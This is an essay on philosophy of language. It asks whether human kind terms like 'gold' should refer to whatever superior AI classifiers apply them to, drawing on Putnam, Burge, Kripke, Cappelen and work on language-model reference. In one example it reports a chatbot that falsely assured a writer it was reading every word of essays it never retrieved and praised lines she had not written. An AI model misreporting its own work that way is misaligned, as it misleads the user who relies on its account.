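# Should human words defer to AI systems that know natural kinds better than we do?

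## Experts, natural kinds and the meaning of words

In the philosophy of language, a natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature regardless of people's interests. Chemical elements are the standard example, and biological species are a more doubtful one. A kind term is a word for a natural kind, such as "gold", "water" or "elm". Most people use kind terms without being able to tell the things they refer to from look-alikes. Someone buying a gold ring, for example, usually can't tell gold from a good imitation and relies on jewellers and assayers who can. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam drew attention to this reliance in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Philosophers have argued since then about whether experts only help other people find out which things are gold or also help settle what the word "gold" refers to.

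AI systems may come to sort metals, minerals or organisms more accurately than any human scientist. If they do, the same question arises about them, namely whether the word "gold", as people use it, should refer to whatever the AI systems apply it to. The answer matters to anyone checking whether an AI's statements are true, since nobody can judge a sentence true or false without first interpreting its words.

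### What a word is true of

The extension of a term is the set of things the term is true of. In Putnam's example, the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Putnam considers it a severe idealisation to speak of "the" extension of a word, because any given object either belongs to a mathematical set or does not, while ordinary words have borderline cases. Many things, for example, are neither clearly trees nor clearly not trees.

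Meaning involves more than extension. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, yet they express different concepts. Philosophers traditionally called the concept a term's intension. They assumed that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a term's intension determines its extension. Together, these assumptions imply that if two speakers are in exactly the same psychological state, their words must apply to the same things. Putnam tried to show that their words can apply to different things.

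### Twin Earth, elms and gold

Putnam's best-known case is an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in almost every detail, down to people who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it has a long and complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same in both places, but after a chemical analysis they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

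Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about what they call "water", the same feelings and the same inner monologue. Putnam argues that something outside their heads still made Oscar's word apply to H2O and his duplicate's word apply to XYZ, as the words of their descendants did in 1950.

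Putnam denies that in 1750 the word covered both liquids, and his argument rests on how people teach words of this sort. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The teacher assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people in the community call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the teacher withdraws the lesson. If the assumption is true, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass. Whether two liquids are the same is a scientific question that may take any amount of investigation to answer, and later work can overturn an answer that once looked certain. On this account, the word already referred to one particular liquid in 1750, even though speakers did not know that liquid's nature.

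Such cases led to semantic externalism, the general view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). That is nearly true of philosophers, though some always disagreed. John Searle thought that once water was discovered to be H2O, speakers could choose either to reserve the word "water" for H2O or to apply it to anything with water's familiar properties.

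In 1750, no expert on Earth or Twin Earth could have told water from XYZ, so that case concerns what physical surroundings contribute to reference and leaves open what other people contribute. Putnam addresses the role of other people in a second case, where Twin Earth has switched the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" and makes its pots and pans of molybdenum. He supposes that only a specialist could tell the two metals apart. Ordinary speakers on the two planets may therefore have the same thoughts about "aluminum" while referring to different metals, but unlike in the water case, a metallurgist from either planet could expose the confusion at once.

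The same thing happens outside science fiction. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet he refers to elms when he says "elm" and to beeches when he says "beech", and nothing in his own mind could account for the difference. Vagueness does not explain it either, because if his word "elm" were vague between the two trees, beeches would be elms, or borderline elms, as he uses the word, and they are not.

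A social arrangement that Putnam named the division of linguistic labor makes up for the speaker's ignorance. He compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold wedding rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether something is really gold. Anyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but doesn't have to learn how to recognise gold, because they can rely on the speakers who know how. Putnam hypothesises that every linguistic community has at least some terms whose criteria are "known only to a subset of the speakers who acquire the terms", and that everyone else's use of those terms depends on what he calls a structured cooperation with that subset.

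Not every word involves a division of linguistic labor, and a word can come to involve one over time. "Chair" involves none. "Water" involved none before the rise of chemistry but does now, because few adults could distinguish water from a liquid that superficially resembled it, and the rest would rely on those few in cases of doubt. Putnam expected the division to spread to more and more words as science advanced and work became more specialised. An AI that could recognise a kind when no human could would extend it further than he had in mind, because chemists would then rely on the AI too.

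Putnam concludes that earlier theories left out two contributions to extension, those of society and the real world. The two usually work together, as when assayers call something gold and it really is the same metal as the local samples. His essay gives no formula for weighing them if they conflict, though in discussing past science he gives much more weight to the world. The phrase "division of linguistic labor" does not settle what to say when the best classifiers and the rest of the community disagree about a kind term.

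### Arthritis and the chain of speakers

Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, gave society a larger role. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

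Burge next imagines that the patient has the same physical history, feels the same pains and hears the same words, but lives in a different community. There, physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the patient's thigh. In the third step, he interprets this case as one where the word does not mean arthritis and the patient has no beliefs about arthritis at all. When this patient says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he expresses a different thought from the original patient.

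Since nothing about the patient's body or inner experience has changed, Burge concludes that the content of a person's thoughts, and not just the reference of their words, depends in part on the social environment. Putnam had argued that meanings "just ain't in the head", but he treated the two Oscars as being in the same psychological state. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Putnam's slogan is misleading because, on Burge's view, the twins' thoughts themselves differ, and what lies outside the head helps determine which thoughts are in it. Burge changes the usage of lexicographers and informed laymen in the arthritis case along with that of physicians, so the case by itself does not give medical experts a special role.

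The third source of these ideas concerns proper names. An older theory held that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity*, the 1980 book of his lectures, Saul Kripke pointed out that speakers often know too little for that. Someone may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something, which does not distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, and still refer to Feynman when using the name. Other speakers have descriptions that fit the wrong person. Suppose someone's only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. A speaker with that belief who says "Gödel" is still talking about Gödel, and has a false belief about him. Kripke also gives a real example. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as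 the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, yet those people do not refer to Dedekind when they say "Peano".

Kripke argues that a defender of the older theory, who might say that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof, would be reasoning in a circle. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", and this attributes it to him only if their word "Gödel" already refers to him. If every speaker fixed the reference by relying on what the others say, the name would never come to refer to anyone, so its reference must at some point depend on something other than what people call by that name.

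*Naming and Necessity* proposes instead that names refer through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, and the name passes from person to person until it reaches speakers who could not identify its bearer. They still refer to that person because of the word's actual history, even the parts they have forgotten or misremember. Each person who picks up the name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark breaks the chain. Kripke claims to offer a better picture of how reference works than descriptions give, but not a complete theory. A causal history may well lead from "Santa Claus" back to some historical saint, for example, yet children who use the name probably do not refer to the saint.

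Putnam applied this picture to kind terms, with samples of a substance in place of the newborn child. The chain and the division of linguistic labor give knowledge different roles, though they are easily confused. Parents need no expertise to name a baby, and later speakers need none to use the name, as long as its history leads back to the right person. But the division of linguistic labor requires that someone in the community be able to recognise gold.

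### Two kinds of deference

The patient in Burge's story immediately accepts his doctor's correction. Philosophers call this deference, and in *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish two attitudes that go by that name. One is epistemic deference, which is taking an expert's word as evidence about the world or, as they put it, assigning high credence to what the experts say about a subject. For example, a woman with a sore knee asks a rheumatologist whether she has arthritis, is told she does, and believes it. She treats the diagnosis much as she would treat a scan, and she can add without contradicting herself that the doctor may be mistaken.

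Semantic deference is letting an expert's use of a word settle what one's own word refers to. A gardener who cannot tell elms from beeches might say that by "elm" she means whatever botanists mean by it. This lets botanists settle which trees her word covers, but it teaches her nothing about any tree. If botanists began to use "elm" for a wider group of trees, her word would cover that group too, and neither she nor they would have made a mistake. By contrast, if the rheumatologist has misread the scan, the woman with the sore knee now has a false belief about her knee.

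The gardener's policy has two readings. She may want to refer to what the botanists refer to, which is how Cappelen and Deutsch phrase it. A botanist can then still be wrong, for example by taking a beech for an elm in poor light. Or she may want her word to refer to whatever the botanists apply theirs to, in which case they cannot mislabel a tree. Letting an AI fix what kind terms refer to means, here, adopting the second policy. Cappelen and Deutsch regard epistemic deference as uncontroversial, but they reject any semantic role for deference to experts and deny that Putnam or Burge ever gave it one.

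### One hundred samples of metal

A truthfulness check compares an AI's statement with the facts, taking the words as the questioner means them. Suppose a traveller from Earth asks a machine on Twin Earth whether her glass contains water, and the machine, using the local word, answers yes. The answer is true in the local language but false as an answer to her question, because by "water" she means H2O.

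A check of this kind requires the examiner to know which things the word applies to, and measurement alone cannot settle that. Putnam remarks that "water" may mean chemically pure water in one context and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. Even with a complete chemical analysis of a bucket from the lake, the examiner could not mark "this is water" right or wrong without knowing which meaning the questioner had in mind.

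Suppose a laboratory has 100 samples of metal, and human chemists and an AI each examine all of them. The chemists call 70 samples gold, and the AI calls 80 gold. Both call 65 of the same samples gold, which leaves 5 that only the chemists call gold, 15 that only the AI calls gold, and 15 that neither calls gold.

| | AI: gold | AI: not gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists: gold | 65 | 5 | 70 |
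| Chemists: not gold | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The numbers are invented. Such a wide split would be very surprising with real gold, because chemists know what the element is and how to test for it. "Gold" stands in for any kind term whose kind an AI might come to understand better than human scientists do.

The chemists and the AI disagree about 20 samples. Which of these are the AI's errors? Take one of the 15 that only the AI calls gold, and suppose that the AI groups it with the other 79 because of a structural feature that chemists have not yet learned to detect. The chemists and the AI may mean the same metal by "gold", in which case one of them has misjudged this sample. Or the AI may mean something different by "gold", as speakers on Twin Earth mean something different by "water". Then the AI's sentence could be true in its own sense and false in the chemists' sense,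 just as the same words about the same thigh are false when Burge's patient says them in one community and true in the other.

The table is consistent with either account. Better instruments would help establish what the sample is like, but the examiner also has to know whether "gold" applies to a metal with that structure. The number of errors therefore depends on what "gold" refers to and on who, if anyone, settles that. If the chemists' own sorting sets the standard, all 20 disagreements are errors by the AI. If the AI's sorting sets it, none are. If nobody's sorting does, the number could be anything from 0 to 20, depending on the metal.

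There are three main positions. The first is that the AI fixes meaning, so once it knows the kind better than any human does, "gold" as humans use it should refer to whatever the AI applies the word to. The second is that the AI only supplies evidence. On this view, "gold" refers to a certain metal because of the word's history and the metal's nature, and the AI's verdicts, however reliable, are testimony about which samples consist of that metal. The third is that human usage stays the standard. On this view, "gold" refers to whatever human speakers' practice with the word picks out, and an AI that sorts the samples differently has either made a mistake or begun to use a different word.

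## The case for letting AI systems fix what kind terms refer to

Putnam's assayers and metallurgists are people, but his division of linguistic labor does not obviously require human experts. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on what AI outputs mean and why, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in about a page that machines could share the experts' role. Their first premise, which they attribute to Putnam and Burge, is that experts have the authority to determine the extension of kind terms. Their second is that AI systems can have contents, meaning that their outputs can be about things in the world and describe them rightly or wrongly. If both premises are true, the meanings that Putnam placed outside the speaker's head could depend on artificial experts as well as human ones. Cappelen and Dever think the step from Putnam to AIs determining meanings "isn't that radical" for a reader who has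 come this far.

Most of the book defends the second premise. Its main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know why that number is about her creditworthiness. The program's arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the same network, trained on different data, could have sorted people by political affiliation or favourite film. Cappelen and Dever look to the program's history for the explanation. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and the program adjusted itself until its scores came close to the assessors'. This resembles Kripke's chain of speakers, except that the links in Kripke's chain are people who intend to use a name as others did. Cappelen and Dever propose to take the existing theories of reference, remove what is peculiar to human beings, and apply the rest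 to machines.

The argument is conditional, and philosophers dispute both premises. Cappelen and Dever support the first with Burge's arthritis case, but that case does not by itself show that medical experts have a special role. Cappelen, writing later with Deutsch, rejects the first premise and holds that speakers can share a reference without deferring to experts.

Both premises, if true, show only that AI systems could determine what kind terms refer to, not that they do or that people should let them. An AI whose words had contents but which knew little about metals would have no better claim to settle the extension of "gold" than any other user of the word. To show that people should let AI systems settle it, a defender of the first position needs an AI that knows the kind better than human scientists do, and a reason why better knowledge gives it authority over the word.

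Cappelen and Dever also consider a rival view, that people should treat a stop-sign detector's output as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the output means anything about stop signs. They call this an interesting alternative and offer no direct objection to it, relying instead on the appeal of their own theory of content. But refuting the rival view would not establish that AI systems fix meaning, because someone can accept that the detector's output means "stop sign" and still treat it as testimony, as the woman with the sore knee treats her rheumatologist's diagnosis.

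### Experts as part of one's own mind

Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion from the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Clark and Chalmers hold that a device outside the body can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Lucie's phone contains the information that Nora lives in Pokfulam. If Lucie is suitably related to her phone, she believes that Nora lives there, even if she could not recall it without looking.

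If a device can hold a person's beliefs, it might also hold some of their competence with concepts. If a chemist relied on an AI as Lucie relies on her phone, the AI's ability to sort metals would count as her own. She would not be deferring to an outside authority when she used the word "gold", because the AI would be part of her. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that human experts can sometimes be part of a speaker's mind in the same way, as long as the speaker can easily get their opinions and defers to them. Meanings would then be inside the mind even on Putnam's and Burge's accounts, because the mind would extend well beyond the skull.

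The relation to the device need not be as close as it is in Clark and Chalmers's own example, a man called Otto who depends on a notebook. They described four features of the case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, automatically accepts what he finds there, and consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past. An AI's discovery about gold would lack the last feature, since no human has endorsed it. But Cappelen and Dever point out that Clark and Chalmers offered the four features as generalisations from one case and were later very liberal, allowing that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. The missing endorsement therefore does not rule the AI out.

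The requirement of automatic acceptance is harder to meet for anyone who wants to check an AI. An examiner who asks whether the AI has sorted a sample correctly is not accepting its verdict automatically, so by this measure the AI is not part of her mind while she examines it.

Being able to sort things is also different from referring to them. An AI attached to Oscar's mind in 1750 would have helped him find out which liquid he had been talking about, but on Putnam's account, the word "water" already referred to that liquid. Cappelen and Dever themselves expect the extended mind to do little to solve the main problem, because someone still has to explain how the artificial part of the mind gets its contents.

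### Taking over an AI's category

So far the AI has sorted things into categories people already have words for. It might instead find a category that no human language can express. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call this alien content. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word mean what it does.) They imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. It finds a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease nobody had noticed, or it might not fit categories such as disease or violence, in which case people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

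An AI could use fluent English to express contents of its own. Translation would then fail, because no human sentence would have the same content. Cappelen and Dever discuss two ways of coping. In what they call bridging, people look for a similar or overlapping content of their own, much as a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. In integration, people take the AI's content into their own language. For example, if an AI sorts objects in a way that no human word captures, people can introduce a new word, "gloobish", and defer to the AI for its meaning.

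Cappelen and Dever distinguish two forms this deference could take. In semantic deference, the deference is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" means "having whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes". In metasemantic deference, the deference only fixes the meaning. If the AI is in fact picking out a certain property, "gloobish" means that property, and the AI is only part of the explanation of how the word came to mean it. Both are semantic deference in the broader sense that contrasts with epistemic deference.

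Building deference to an AI into a word's meaning is easy but achieves very little. Cappelen and Dever note that anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain phrase in Homer's Greek means. A person who knows no Greek can then use the word, but understands no more of Homer than before. People want integration to give them the AI's content itself, and this requires deference to fix the word's meaning without being part of it.

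Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is easy. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, but it may not make sense to respect an AI, and an AI may not have knowledge as people understand it. Even if people can defer to an AI, the habit of deference that passes meanings between human speakers may not pass them from an alien language into a human one.

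They think the difficulty goes beyond deference, because people who want to share the AI's contents have to know what gives it those contents. If its words get their contents from causal interaction with other users, people might acquire the contents by interacting with the AI for long enough. If the contents depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness between speakers, an AI may be unable to take part in them, and integration could be hard or even impossible.

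Even if people overcome all of this, integration doesn't fully support the first position. "Gloobish" is a new word, so the AI's category doesn't displace an existing one. In the example of the 100 metal samples, the chemists could call the AI's 80 samples gloobish, study what they have in common, and go on using "gold" as before. Defenders of the first position would need a further argument that the old word should refer to the AI's category.

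Under integration, the AI can also be wrong. If "gloobish" means a certain property, and a faulty sensor makes the red light flash at a sample without that property, the sample is not gloobish. Nothing in Cappelen and Dever's account of integration supports the stronger policy of counting every label the AI gives as correct.

### Changing experts

Someone who wants an old word to refer to the AI's category can appeal to precedent. Communities have handed the job of recognising kinds to new experts before. Chemists took on the job for "water" because they could tell water from liquids that resembled it, a reason that has nothing to do with their being human. If an AI could tell gold from its look-alikes where no chemist could, the same reason would favour the AI. A community that accepted every earlier change of experts would have to explain why it refused this one.

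This argument is stronger if, as Cappelen and Dever hold, it is a contingent matter what fixes the meanings of a community's words. Externalism suits English partly because English speakers are disposed to accept correction from experts. If people had ignored experts and the history of their words, a different theory would have suited their language. It seems to follow that if people came to accept an AI's corrections as readily as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's, the AI would have the same standing as the doctor.

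Whether it follows depends on whether people's habits of accepting correction help make externalism true of their language or are only evidence that it is true, a question Cappelen and Dever leave open. If they are only evidence, a new habit of accepting an AI's corrections would not by itself give the AI any authority over words. The habit is also ambiguous, since someone who accepts a correction because she thinks the AI knows more about metals behaves just like someone who is letting the AI settle what "gold" refers to.

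One weakness of the precedent is that, if Putnam was right about "water", the arrival of chemists changed who could recognise the liquid but not what the word applied to. So the history supports trusting a better classifier, human or not, but it gives no example of new experts changing what an old word applies to. A defender could reply that what "water" applied to was partly unsettled until chemists' practice settled it. That would contradict Putnam's reading of the case, and the argument from continuity would then depend on a disputed history of science.

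A community may defer only to human experts because they are already part of it. Chemists learned the word "water" from other speakers and kept using it with them, so they were never outsiders who imposed a word of their own. An AI would need some comparable connection with the community whose word it was using.

### What AI systems know about natural kinds

A case from September 2026 comes fairly close to the premise that an AI knows some natural kind better than any human scientist, though its merits are in dispute. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic compared the system to CRISPR, the repeating bacterial DNA sequences that some gene-editing medicines are now based on.

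Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a massive database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to the company, 950 AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks independently, worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking member of the group. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

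Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, challenged the company's account. Rodríguez Mestre, who says he used Claude extensively for his doctoral research, told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same viral sequences and that "it is essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a Copenhagen expert's claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If Claude's finding drew partly on that research, some of the knowledge behind it came from human experts. Even if Claude got there independently, human scientists had apparently found the same thing.

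Outside scientists were interested but cautious. According to Scripps News, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the preliminary results did not demonstrate gene editing or explain exactly what was happening. No peer-reviewed journal has published the research, and Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown.

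So the case falls short of the premise that AI systems know natural kinds better than we do. By the company's figures, the agents were much faster than a person would have been, but speed is not better knowledge of a kind. They looked for members of a kind that biologists had already identified and named. The premise would require sequences that the agents classified correctly and human experts got wrong even after studying them, and nobody has reported any. At the pace of this search, agents could soon be classifying far more sequences than biologists have time to examine, which would make disagreements between them more likely but also harder to notice.

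The enzyme system also shows how little people need to know to introduce a new kind term. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria, and its use in medicine came later. Biologists could name the new system by pointing to the sequences and applying the name to whatever system those sequences belong to, as a teacher points to a glass and says "this is water". Later research would show what else the name covers, and helping to find the sequences would not make Claude the authority on that.

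### Whether a model's words refer

Even if an AI did know a natural kind best, its use of "gold" could settle what people's word refers to only if its own word referred to something. Philosophers disagree about whether the words of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refer to anything. These models learn to produce text from enormous quantities of mostly human-written text.

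Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. His knowledge can't explain it, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and that sentence was false.

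A language model may have been trained on the same sentence that Luke read. The usual objection is that the model has only had access to strings of symbols, not the things they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings' history of human use connects them to things in the world, whether or not the model can trace the connection. They also accept Putnam's account of "beech", so a model might refer to beeches without being able to recognise one.

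The case then depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen count its ability to converse in ordinary ways in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. A model may lack the intention to use a word as the community does. They suspect that the required intention is minimal, since small children refer to things without thinking explicitly about language, but they leave open whether a model can have it.

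They also describe Izzy, a person who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to send sensible messages, most people would probably say he had joined the community and that his words referred to things outside the chamber. The example works well against the objection that text alone can't connect words with the world. It is less helpful on intentions, because Izzy is human and readers will readily assume he has them.

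In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that a word's history is not enough to determine its reference. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to cite a difference between what happened and some alternative. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because people on Earth have never dealt with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone has called "water" also contained oxygen.

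Ostertag argues that chemists do not use "water" uniformly, in reply to the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists and that chemists, in scientific exchanges, use the word only for pure samples of H2O. A chemist who asks for warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature wants something that is mostly H2O, while one who makes the same request for an isotope-sensitive experiment wants something more specific. A theory that appeals only to the history of words cannot determine which of these uses other speakers defer to.

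This objection applies to human speech as much as to model output, and hardly anyone concludes that people fail to refer to water. It shows that reference requires something besides history, but not that models lack it. As Ostertag reads Kripke, the further requirement is each speaker's intention to preserve the word's reference. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models from referring if they can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds.

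His second condition is awkward for anyone who wants AI systems to fix meaning. A defender could argue that the AI's words refer because reference does not depend on deference, but would then have to explain why the reference of people's words should depend on deference to the AI. The variation in chemists' usage poses another problem, because if experts apply "water" more strictly in one experiment than in another, "whatever the experts apply it to" does not pick out a single extension. An AI that drew the boundaries of a kind differently for different purposes would raise the same problem.

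Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Ostertag. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if suitable intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. In one example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners can all see the sports bat, and they conclude that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant.

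Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deference alone does not remove the need for intentions. If Sita only overheard the sentence and repeats that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her report depends on what the original speaker intended. They extend the point to words in general, because any string of sounds or letters could have had countless other meanings. Even with an established convention, a listener has to know which convention applies, since "boot" is footwear in Canadian English and may be the luggage space of a car in British English.

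If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an AI cannot fix the reference of "gold", because its output "this is gold" has no literal meaning that people could defer to when they use the word. The AI could still be useful to a chemist, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs of language models. Their position is close to the view that AI systems only supply evidence, though on their account the evidence would be more like an instrument reading than testimony.

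Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that there are strong reasons to deny that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they hold that words can be meaningful without such intentions, even when people use them. If a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats", she has said something false about rats, although she never intended to mention them. Stone and Stojnić also describe a doctor who points to a room and orders medication for the patient inside, not realising that two patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who gives the medication to the patient now in the room can fairly claim to have followed the instruction.

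On their account, which word a speaker has produced depends on the item that the speaker's mental vocabulary supplied and on that item's causal history. It also explains why Sita said something false. Her mind supplied the word for the animal, and no separate intention is needed to determine which word she used. Stone and Stojnić argue that something similar happens in a language model. During training, the model's representation of "racket" in sentences with "tennis" and "serve" moves away from its representation of "racket" in sentences with "din" and "banging". The model then uses one or the other when it produces text, and each traces back through the training data to human use of a particular word.

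The words a model produces have their ordinary meanings. The model only has to act in accordance with the conventions of English, not take part in them, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. Stone and Stojnić stress that this is a low bar, since a meaningful sentence may still be false or misleading, and the chatbot need not have meant anything by it.

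Stone and Stojnić's account handles the slip about rats well, which is a serious problem for the claim that intentions determine which word a speaker has used. The account is less secure when applied to machines, because it then depends on a likeness between human word selection and patterns of activation in a network, which they admit are not straightforward to analyse.

### Where a model's "gold" gets its reference

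Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's words may refer because of the history of human use, and Stone and Stojnić also give that history a central role. On either account, a language model's word "gold" refers to gold because people used the word for gold in the text the model learned it from. The model depends on human speakers for what its word refers to, much as Putnam depends on botanists for what "elm" refers to.

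Stone and Stojnić give an example of what this means for judging an AI. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had not written, but it had not retrieved the essays. Critics can call its assurances false because "reading" has its ordinary meaning in them. If the word had meant whatever ChatGPT applied it to, the assurances would have been true.

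A model could still inherit a word from people and then learn more than they know about the kind the word refers to. It might know more about gold than today's chemists do, roughly as the chemists of 1950 knew more about it than the speakers of 1750 did. But "gold" would already refer to a certain metal, and the model would know more about that metal. It could be the best judge of what is gold without fixing what the word refers to.

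Some AI systems learn categories without human labels. Cappelen and Dever imagine one such system, a data-mining program that searches a bank's loan records for patterns. If its classifications led to better lending decisions, the bank might conclude that the program had found a feature worth attending to, without knowing what that feature was. Knowing the program's purpose would not help much, just as a human adviser who picked good loans would not reveal what feature he looked for by saying only that he chose loans that were good for the bank.

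A program of this kind might sort metals without relying on the human use of "gold". Because its category would be independent of ours, people would need some reason to think that the category was gold and not something else. They could introduce a new word for it, "gloobish", which would defer to the program without the program deferring to them. A language model that says "gold" because people do is different, since its word already takes its reference from theirs. If their word also took its reference from the model's, each side would be relying on the other to settle what counts as gold.

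## The case that experts supply evidence and never fix meaning

Cappelen and Deutsch, who reject semantic deference to experts, call their own view pure externalism. On this view, people who say "gold" refer to the same thing because the word's causal history connects them, and they need not defer even to other speakers. If this is right, the argument for artificial experts fails, and an AI that knew gold better than any chemist would provide excellent evidence about gold but would not fix what "gold" means.

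### What Putnam and Burge claimed about experts

Most philosophers take Putnam to say that our uses of "beech" and "elm" are meaningful because we defer to people who can tell the trees apart, a reading stated by a character in the dialogue in *Disagreement and Deference* (2003). Cappelen and Deutsch find only two claims in Putnam's text. The first is that a person can be competent with the word "gold" without being able to recognise gold, and the second is that the community as a whole has the ability that the person lacks. When Putnam writes that ordinary speakers can rely on a special group, they take him to mean that speakers rely on it to find out whether something is gold. They accept the first claim but doubt the second, since people could use the word "COVID" before anyone knew how to recognise every case of it.

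They also point out that the word "deference" never occurs in Putnam's essay. This doesn't settle much, because Putnam did write that other speakers' use of a term depends on cooperation with those who know its criteria, which sounds like more than asking for information. His 1750 case is better evidence for their reading. Putnam held that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750, when nobody on Earth could have told it from XYZ, so he cannot have thought that every kind term needs experts to give it a reference.

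Cappelen and Deutsch replace "arthritis" with a name to show how little Burge's argument depends on doctors. All Max knows about a man called Alfred is that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin, Albert, had been given the name "Alfred" and had done everything Alfred did, Max's body and inner experience would be the same, but he would be thinking about Albert. Nobody in this story is an expert. Doctors appear in Burge's story because they introduced the word "arthritis", as Alfred's parents introduced his name, and introducing a word takes no special knowledge of the thing it names.

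Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, note that Burge justifies his description of the patient partly by the patient's readiness to accept correction from a doctor or a dictionary. This detail of Burge's case fits the common reading better, but Cappelen and Deutsch can treat the readiness as mere evidence of what the patient's word already meant.

### Which experts?

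Anyone who thinks experts fix the meaning of "arthritis" has to say who the experts are. Cappelen and Deutsch consider people who know the disease, people who know the word, and people who know both.

A rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin could be the world's best judge of arthritis, but it is hard to see how she could settle the meaning of an English word she has never heard. A linguist who knows the word's history and grammar may be as confused about the disease as any patient. That leaves the ordinary English-speaking doctor, who knows both the word and the disease. Since Mandarin speakers surely don't defer to English-speaking doctors about their own word, the proposal has to be that each language's experts are the people who speak it and know the disease.

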